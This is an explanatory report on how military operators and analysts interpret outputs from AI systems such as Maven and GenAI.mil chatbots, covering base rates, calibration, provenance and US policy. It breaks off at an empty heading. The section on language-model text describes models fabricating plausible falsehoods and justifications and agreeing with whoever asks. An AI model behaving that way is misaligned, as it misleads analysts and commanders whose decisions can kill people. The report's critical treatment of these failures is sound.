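# Accountability, transparency and the critical reading of AI outputs by military operators and analysts

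## How AI outputs reach military operators and analysts

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a classification, ranking, summary or recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such software to the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Today's military versions learn patterns from data instead. Armed forces use them to find objects in satellite and drone imagery, sort intercepted communications, propose targets and draft reports, but people remain answerable for the actions that follow.

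Before relying on an AI output, military operators and analysts need to judge what it shows, how likely it is to be wrong in the case at hand, and what would check it. This skill is called critical interpretation. The questions are what it requires of a soldier or an intelligence officer in practice, whether the people who now use these systems have it, and whether an armed force can teach it. Some of the evidence comes from pilots and doctors, who faced the same problem earlier.

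### From a satellite image to a strike

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs some farmland. A computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, draws a box around a shape beside a barn and attaches the label "missile launcher" and the number 0.87. The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence and managing targets, then highlights the image for an intelligence analyst. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In that account, work passes through the software from the analyst to the people who choose targets, then to the unit that fires, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

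The analyst has to work out what the box on the image marks. The object might be a launcher, a decoy or a grain trailer. Older images would show whether it was there last month, and radar or intercepted radio traffic might identify it. The analyst then writes a judgement, and other people act on it without repeating the work.

US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary" and that a commander is considering for possible action. A launcher is therefore not automatically a target, and a unit that nominates one must explain how it connects to an effect the commander wants. The staff then take the nomination through vetting, validation, listing and prioritization, in that order, according to the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*. Vetting tests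 the intelligence behind the nomination. Validation tests whether striking the object would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. Objects with restrictions on attack go on separate lists. A military lawyer advises the commander and staff throughout, and the commander or a delegate approves the list.

Planners next match the target to a weapon and a unit. Maven can also support this stage. According to the Department of War, a rocket-artillery unit in one recent Scarlet Dragon exercise received targeting data through the system while it practised loading and deploying its launcher from a transport aircraft. After the strike, analysts carry out a combat assessment, using new images to judge what the weapon did. The target may go back on the list, depending on what they find.

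The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into a cycle of six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission and the assessment. Some steps can run at the same time. Deliberate targeting works through the cycle in advance, for targets that planners already know about. Dynamic targeting handles targets that emerge during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, so the same checks have to fit into much less time.

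Outputs lose supporting evidence as they pass from analyst to commander. The commander may see only a symbol on a map and a line of text, without the image and 0.87 confidence score that the analyst saw. Old errors can reach commanders the same way, as apparently happened with the out-of-date intelligence maps behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Speed is the main reason armies want the software. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that officers of the 18th Airborne Corps credit AI tools with cutting the time a target spends in their process "from days to minutes". Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was supported by more than 2,000 staff, though the comparison rests on exercises rather than combat. Army leaders hoped to go further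 and make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The analyst's task and the operator's

An analyst turns collected information into an intelligence judgement for others to act on. An operator, such as a member of an air-defence crew or a targeting cell, uses a system to take or approve action. A US joint staff divides the two jobs between its intelligence and operations directorates.

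Analysts and operators need to know different things because they have different options. An analyst can often ask for another image, wait for a second source, or write that the evidence is weak. The danger is that the analyst passes on a model's label as if it were a finding, because later readers will see the analyst's sentence and may never see the image. An operator has a narrower choice, often just whether to approve or hold back, and has to make it while the opportunity or threat lasts. The operator can't redo the analysis, but can still notice that an output doesn't fit the situation, ask the one question that would expose a mistake, and refuse to approve.

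Maven brings the jobs of analyst and operator closer together. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described in a talk identifying a target, choosing a course of action and carrying it out "all from one system". Maven also adapts its interface to each user's role and security clearance, so an analyst and an operator discussing the same target may see different information.

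### Scores, rankings and written text

The box around the launcher is a detection, and its label is a classification. The 0.87 is a confidence score, a number the model attaches to its output that may not match how often the model is right. Models of this kind do comparatively narrow tasks, such as spotting vehicles in video, picking out a signal, or matching a face. Their accuracy depends on how closely the scene resembles the images they were trained on. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because a detection is a claim about something visible, which someone can check against the image.

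A ranked list or a recommended course of action is harder to check. In the Iran war, by Klare's account, commanders could have Maven list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. The system also picked out the friendly unit best placed to strike, proposed a direction of attack and munitions, and could produce a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports. Some of this rests on physics, such as whether a missile can reach a given point, but a photograph cannot show that one radar is more important than another. The ranking depends on criteria somebody chose and on assumptions about how the enemy will react, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for predicting human behaviour. Readers also cannot tell from a list what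 is missing from it.

Text is the newest kind of output. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on enormous quantities of writing to produce fluent prose on request. Soldiers and officials can ask it to summarise a stack of reports, answer a question in plain English or draft a briefing. Its mistakes are hard to see. CSET cautions that these models present false information confidently and make up justifications for it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) likewise notes that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. A false sentence in a good summary reads like the sentences around it, so it is harder to spot than a misplaced box on a photograph, which looks wrong to a trained eye. To catch it, the reader has to check the sources, which is possible only if the text comes with its provenance,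 the record of the sources and processing steps behind it.

The three kinds of output increasingly appear on the same screen. In late 2024 the Pentagon's suppliers integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Maven. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and others. A user of such a combined system may see a detection, its place in a ranking and a paragraph that explains both. Unless the language model drew on some other source, the paragraph adds no evidence that the object beside the barn is a launcher, though a user can easily mistake it for a second opinion.

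### How widely armed forces use these systems

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. A May 2024 contract with Palantir, which builds the current system, was meant to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference that the number had passed 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, which came between those two counts, US forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help, or about 340 a day.

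Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. The Corps had already replaced its manual procedure for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, adds that the military uses Maven to process about six million pages of text a day. Allies are also buying the system. Poland signed a contract for it in November, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts the contract's value at $300 million.

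Far more people use AI through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its personnel commercial chatbots. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT. The military's ChatGPT is allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*), and officials plan to put leading models on the secret and top-secret networks as well. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI before the present administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day after that report, Graham (2026) cited another official's higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw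 more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but either means that more than half of the workforce has tried these tools. Pentagon officials have boasted of using the portal for work as important as reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

The growth is deliberate, as the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims to make the US military "AI-first" by removing barriers to adoption. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, interviewed by Desmarais for *AI on the battlefield*, thinks that the US military is still in a trial phase with chatbots and that earlier administrations were more careful about safeguards.

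Other armies at war have their own systems. Kahn and colleagues name three in Ukraine (Delta, GisArta and Kropyva) that pool battlefield sensor data, let soldiers query it and offer recommendations. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Outsiders know less about these systems than about Maven, and what they know about Maven comes largely from officials and Palantir. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. The user counts measure how many people open the software, not how well they read its outputs.

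### Terms for misplaced trust and for responsibility

Researchers have named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an automated output that should have been followed, as when a driver stays in a traffic jam because they don't believe the detour suggested by a satnav that has been right all month. Kahn and colleagues stress that these are distinct tendencies and not two ends of one scale, so reducing excessive trust need not make people distrustful.

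Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong automated advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. A writer using a spell-checker makes a commission error by accepting "defiantly" where "definitely" belonged, and an omission error by leaving "form" in place of "from" because no red line appeared. In the invented case, striking a grain trailer would be a commission error, and failing to look for a real launcher because the model had drawn no box would be an omission error.

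The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. People do this with weather forecasts. They plan a picnic around tomorrow's forecast but mostly ignore the one for a fortnight away, because they have had years to compare forecasts with the actual weather. A targeting officer who rarely learns whether an object the system labelled a launcher was one has much less evidence for judging when to rely on it.

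Someone is accountable for a decision if they can be identified as responsible for it, can explain it, and can face consequences for it. Transparency means showing how a system produced an output, what data it used, and how people used the output in a decision. When a bank turns down a loan, transparency lets the applicant see which figures counted against them, and accountability means that a particular manager must defend the refusal and can face consequences for it. Either can exist without the other. An army could keep a complete log of how Maven ranked a target without making anyone in particular answer for approving it. It could also hold a commander to account for a strike even if the commander has no way to find out why the target was on the list.

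## What it takes to read an AI output correctly

Calibrated trust depends on how accurate a system is in the case at hand. The screen rarely shows that figure, so the reader has to estimate it. Most of the reasoning requires only school arithmetic and a rough idea of how the software works, but the answers are often far from people's first guesses.

### What a label claims

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that the Americans had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim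 of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

On that account the detection was correct, since there was a vehicle where the software found one. But a model that finds vehicles gives no information about who is inside them or what they intend, so someone has to get that from other evidence. Similarly, detecting a building doesn't establish that it is a barracks. A careful reader first restates the output as only what the model's training supports, for example that an object resembles the vehicles in the training pictures, and then works out what else would have to be true before anyone acted on it.

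### How often a flag is right

Even the narrow claim may be wrong, and how often it is wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain the thing sought.

In a hypothetical region of 10,000 buildings, 100 are military. A detector flags 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flags are correct.

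An analyst looking at a flag needs to know the share of flagged buildings that are military. Many people would guess that this is nearer 90%, but 90% is the share of military buildings that the detector flags. An overall accuracy figure can mislead in the same way. This detector sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, although a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

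Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting buildings. Its most convenient form uses odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (chance of a flag if the building is military ÷ chance of a flag if it is not)

Before the flag, the odds that a building is military are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the evidence is. Here it is 90% ÷ 5% = 18. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 2 in 13, again about 15%.

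Inside a fenced compound where half of the buildings are military, the odds start at 1 to 1. The same flag from the same detector raises them to 18 to 1, which means the building is military with a probability of about 95%. Software that searches whole provinces works mostly where the starting odds are low. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that long after Maven's introduction in Ukraine it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 500 square kilometres would produce 5,000 incorrect detections.

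A flag that is right 15% of the time is still useful, because it has cut 10,000 buildings to 585 that need a closer look. Suppose a radar-based detector of the same quality now examines those 585, and its errors are independent of the image detector's. A shed that the image detector wrongly flagged is then no more likely than any other shed to be wrongly flagged by the radar detector. The radar detector will flag 81 of the 90 military buildings and about 25 of the 495 others, so a building that both detectors flag has about a 77% probability of being military (81 of about 106). If the radar detector doesn't flag a building, the probability falls from 15% to about 2%.

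That gain depends entirely on the two sources being independent. A source that repeats the image detector's result would flag all 585 buildings again, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%. Real sources are often only partly independent. If both detectors tend to mistake long metal-roofed sheds for vehicle garages, and the radar repeats half of the image detector's false alarms, two flags together are right only about 25% of the time. An analyst who sees two symbols agree on a map therefore has to ask why both might be wrong.

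### What a confidence score means

Detectors usually attach a score to each flag. A detector is calibrated if, at every score, the proportion of flags that are correct equals the score. For example, nine in ten of a calibrated detector's flags with a score of 0.9 are correct.

To measure calibration, testers need many cases for which they know the true answer. They group the outputs by score and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. Suppose a test covers 1,000 detections. Of 500 with scores around 0.9, 350 are right (70%). Of 300 around 0.7, 180 are right (60%), and of 200 around 0.5, 100 are right (50%). The gaps are 20, 10 and 0 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the detections gives the expected calibration error, here 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 13 points. This average doesn't show users that the scores in this test are least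 trustworthy at the top, where people are most inclined to rely on them.

A wrong label can get a high score for several reasons. The neural networks behind most image recognition give each label they can assign a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the correct label's score towards 1 on the training pictures, and can keep doing so after the network has stopped improving on new ones. The network also compares only the labels on its list, so if the list includes launchers, tanks and lorries but no grain trailers, it may label a grain trailer a launcher and give that label a high score.

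The base rate also affects what a score means. Suppose developers calibrated a model on pictures, half of which showed launchers. In that collection, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1. The odds started out even, so the evidence in the picture multiplied them by 9. In a district where one object in 100 is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 99. The screen still shows 0.9, but the object is a launcher only about 8% of the time.

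In an Air Force test made public in 2021, an experimental targeting program was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident, according to Major General Daniel Simpson in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a time, from a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the training data. Because both the angle and the number of missiles had changed, the test doesn't show which change caused the errors, but a user who saw only the confidence scores would have had no warning of either.

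In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, the pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a soldier whose small drone reports three men on a trail and gives them a 59% chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. They want soldiers to understand that 41 out of 100 such groups would not be hostile. This is useful for anyone who would treat 59% as a "yes", but it assumes that the score is calibrated. To check that, armies would have to find out afterwards whether each group with such a score was hostile, which they often can't do.

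Eichler and Thompson also warn against the opposite mistake, citing the 2016 US presidential election. Forecasters gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance, and when he won, many people decided that the forecasts had failed. But an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A single result is weak evidence of whether a score is any good, so soldiers need a system's record over many cases to judge it. If they drop the system after one wrong flag, they may lose a useful tool.

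Some AI outputs have hardly any track record to judge them by. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, distinguishes classifications, which someone can in principle verify, from predictions of an enemy's intentions. A plan's outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious pattern can work. Pfaff concludes that calibration and similar measures help least with outputs about the future. This is most convincing for one-off judgements. If a system made hundreds of similar short-range forecasts and a staff recorded the outcomes, they could measure its calibration much as meteorologists do. Even a perfect record would leave the next case uncertain. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare this to tossing a coin a thousand times, which can establish that it lands heads half the time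 but doesn't help anyone predict the next toss.

### Where someone has set the threshold

Most systems show a detection only if its score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The table compares a lower and a higher threshold for the same detector, using invented figures for the hypothetical region of 10,000 buildings.

| Threshold | Military buildings found | Military buildings missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
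|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a unit is searching for launchers that could fire on it, and missing one is 20 times as bad as wasting an analyst's time on a false alarm. The unit should look into anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a launcher, so even the low setting is worth using. If the flags are used to build a strike list, false alarms can kill civilians. Almost half of the flags are wrong even at the high setting, so the list needs further evidence whichever setting is used.

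CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to change software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Users then need to know when someone changes a setting. If the number of flags in a valley halves overnight, the enemy may have left, or a colleague may have raised the threshold. The absence of flags in an area is also much weaker evidence that no military buildings are there at the high setting, where the detector misses 40 of every 100, than at the low one, where it misses two.

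### When conditions differ from the training data

Every figure so far holds only if the detector performs in the field as it did in testing. An image model learns whatever patterns separated the labelled objects in its training pictures, including patterns in the background. When the background changes, some of what the model learned no longer applies. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with overhead photographs of Houston, Russia and Germany, taken from research on finding flooded buildings. The landscapes look so different that a model trained on images of Houston might well fail in the other two. Users can sometimes easily see performance getting worse, but not always.

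Maven's first algorithms, which the Pentagon tried in Somalia in 2017, labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The models improved, and *Point, click, destroy* puts success rates in Afghanistan at 70%. The rate fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

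In early 2022 the same thing happened in Ukraine. The algorithms performed poorly in snow and couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for judging the damage after a strike. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, the suppliers retrained the models on them, and the scores began to recover. But retraining took time, and an army most wants fast detections in the opening days of a war.

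The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times's summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models tested are now at least two years old. The comparison with people is also shaky, because Manson says that Maven's staff had no baseline for human performance and found it hard to say whether the algorithms were better or worse. "Accuracy" could also mean either the share of flags that were right or the share of objects that the software found, which are 15% and 90% in the hypothetical region.

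Newer information is less complete. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and Maven's developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says that accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that on a boat with a single camera a drop of spray can interrupt the tracking. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now get them within minutes with the detections already marked. He gave no figure for how many of those detections are right.

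A human analyst is not always the safer choice. Before one planned drone strike, an analyst needed 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's team later ran the same video through the software, it detected the shepherd in under a second. Software can also examine far more than any number of analysts could, so it often makes sense to let it search and have people check what it finds.

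Unlike bad weather, camouflage is a deliberate attempt by an enemy to defeat observation. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measured rate, but a lower detection rate makes the absence of an alert weaker evidence that no target is there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a wood hides a launcher, and the detector flags nothing. If the detector normally finds 90% of launchers and has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance falls to about 10%. If camouflage has cut the detection rate to 40%, the chance falls only to 39%, and the wood still needs searching.

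Users can find out some of this for themselves. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the agency keeps many Maven models because it can tailor them to different situations. An analyst can therefore ask which model drew the box and what data it was trained on. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also introduced a standard model card, a short document that typically sets out a model's purpose, the data its developers used and how it performed in tests.

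A unit can also test the detector on objects its analysts have already identified in the same area and weather. If a detector that is supposed to find 90% of vehicles finds only 8 of 20 known ones, something is probably wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, since the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 65%, but they are enough to show that the advertised figure doesn't hold there that day.

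### Where the data came from, and when

A detector can work perfectly and still contribute to a wrong conclusion if the data it relies on is out of date. The school in Minab stood on ground that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. According to accounts gathered by Air Force Times, the American targeting coordinates came from intelligence that nobody had updated since. Better image recognition would not have corrected a database entry that nobody compared with a new image. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing such entries with public services like Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

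An output's provenance record has to give the reader several dates to compare, because the day a satellite took a picture, the day an analyst last confirmed what it showed and the moment the symbol appeared on the screen can be years apart. In documentation quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir promises users a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. The display is live, but a symbol that loaded two seconds ago may rest on a judgement from ten years ago.

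Provenance also shows whether sources are independent. Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS, and it combines them on one map. This saves analysts much work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. But the same observation can also appear several times in such a system. If a satellite image produces a detection, an analyst mentions the detection in a report, a clerk copies the report into a target database, and a language model cites the database in a summary, the commander has four items that agree but all come from one observation. Once the detection is known, the other three add no evidence, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

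Human approval needs the same scrutiny. Maven lets people validate its models' labels, so a target's record may show that an analyst has confirmed it. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Such an approval adds almost nothing to the odds that the label is correct. An approval counts as a second source only if the analyst looked at something besides the box the model drew and would have rejected a wrong label, so a useful record includes what the analyst examined.

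Even a complete record of one target doesn't show how the whole collection was assembled. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask how the data reached the system, how often it is updated and what irregularities it might contain. If drones have flown mostly over one road, that road will have the most detections, so a map of detections will partly reflect where the drones flew.

### Text from language models

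Everything above also applies to generated text, though its errors arise differently. A large language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, given the request and what it has already written. Further training makes the results more accurate and useful, but the model can still produce an answer when the sources don't contain one. It may fill a gap in the reporting with an invented but plausible unit name, date or grid reference. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and the Air Force encountered them in its own trials, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

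The tone of an AI output doesn't help a reader find its errors. If a model writes that an attack is "highly likely", the phrase doesn't reflect a measured frequency unless someone has tested how often such statements prove true. The model's internal probabilities are for the next piece of text, and a very probable sentence can still be false.

Small error rates also add up over a long document. If a model gets 99% of its sentences right and its errors are independent, a 40-sentence briefing will contain at least one false sentence about a third of the time (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). A reader who has found ten sentences in a row accurate has little reason to read the eleventh more carefully.

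Fradella and White (2026) explain in *AI is writing police reports* that AI-written police reports can contain errors even after officers review them, and that studies find the software doesn't save time. An officer has usually attended the incident and can compare the report with their own memory of it. An intelligence analyst reviewing a summary of other people's reporting has no such memory, so the analyst's review is likely to catch fewer errors unless it includes the original documents.

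Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, which Manson mentions among the difficulties of using them for strategy in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). One cause is that developers train the models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. An analyst who asks for the evidence that a building is a command post may get a persuasive paragraph, and may get another by asking in a fresh session for the evidence that the same building is a clinic. If the model would have supported either view, its support has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the analyst has learned nothing about the building. Asking a neutral question first ("what is this building used for, and which reports disagree?") reduces the problem, and asking the question both ways shows how large it is.

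Manson notes that developers can have a model check its answer before passing it on. This can catch slips, but the model may repeat its error, like the radar detector that mistakes the same sheds for garages. Its check is therefore less reliable than having someone else look at the sources.

Citations can help a reader check an AI summary against its sources, but only if the reader opens them. A cited document may not exist, or may not support the sentence that cites it. A citation that supports only a weaker claim is harder to notice. For example, a field report might read "a resident said he had seen lorries enter the compound in March", and the summary might turn this into "military vehicles use the compound". The citation is real, and most readers would accept it at a glance. But the summary has left out the date, hidden the reliance on a single source, and made the lorries military.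 Omitted reports are even harder to notice, because no citation points to them. A reader can find them only by reading some of the original reports that the summary doesn't cite.

Combining text with detections can compound the errors of both. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can identify patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. In the hypothetical region, 85% of the flags are false. If most of these are farm sheds, a model that summarises them might clearly describe a build-up of military buildings in the farming districts, and could cite hundreds of detections as evidence.

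### Questions to ask of any output

A competent reader would want answers to the following questions before relying on an output:

- What exactly does it claim, and what else would have to be true before anyone acted on it?
- How common is the thing in this place, and what share of the system's flags here have turned out to be right?
- Who checked the confidence score against real outcomes, on what kind of cases, and where is the threshold?
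- How do the terrain, weather, sensor or enemy's camouflage differ from those in the training and test data?
- When did a sensor or a person last observe this?
- Which other source supports it without depending on the same observation?
- If it is text, do the cited documents support each important sentence, and would the model have agreed with the opposite suggestion?
- What would show that it is wrong, and can anyone look for that in time?

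An analyst with an afternoon can work through all of these questions, and then has to express the result in words a commander will understand, for which intelligence agencies have standard terms. An operator with 72 seconds doesn't have time to answer them all. But the answers about scores, thresholds and training data are the same for every output a given model produces in one place on one day, so a unit can establish them before the shift and post them beside the screen. The operator looking at the supposed launcher beside the barn would then only have to ask how old the image is, whether any other evidence points to a launcher, and whether there is time to get another look.

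## What law, doctrine and ethics ask of the person who decides

An operator who doesn't ask how old an image is may have broken no rule. Several laws and policies do make parts of critical interpretation a duty, but they bind different people, and the most detailed American policy doesn't cover much of the software that operators and analysts now use.

### American policy

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The "traceable" principle requires that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that the methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. Good documentation therefore satisfies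 only part of the principle if nobody in a targeting cell can understand it. The principle doesn't specify how much understanding is "appropriate", so whoever designs the training has to decide.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, incorporates all five principles. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do and how to use it with care. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations under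 realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures.

The directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, but people often think it requires more. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out, about the 2012 version, that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". There is also no agreed definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew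 with a missile approaching cannot deliberate like a staff planning next week's strikes. But an operator can't learn from the directive how much checking is enough.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. It covers targeting software built into a weapon, even if the software only points out possible targets to an operator. It appears not to cover Maven, which can propose a target for another unit's weapon to hit, and it certainly doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence summaries. The duty to certify operators' training therefore doesn't clearly apply to the people for whom that training matters most.

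The rules are also changing. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the directive's latest update as January 2023. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue another. Anyone who needs the rule in force should check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

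The 2020 principles remained part of the directive, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 shifted the emphasis of "responsible AI" towards what a model's answers contain. The principles also deal with what the model's user understands. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes an order for the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line. As Defense One (2026) reported, the strategy's section on responsible AI rejects models with ideological "tuning", and the strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". If suppliers can't restrict lawful uses, more of the limits have to come from the law.

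Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June memorandum as part of a more careful turn, partly because it demands rigorous testing. The memorandum's passage on accountability is narrower than its heading suggests. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but there is no mention of misidentified targets. The order on training is broader. It gave officials 120 days to develop and implement a curriculum on the use, capabilities and limitations of AI systems for relevant personnel across the military and the intelligence agencies. Unlike the directive's training duty, this order could cover an analyst who uses a chatbot.

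Congress may add further requirements. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill under which commanders and operators would exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

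### International commitments and the British rules

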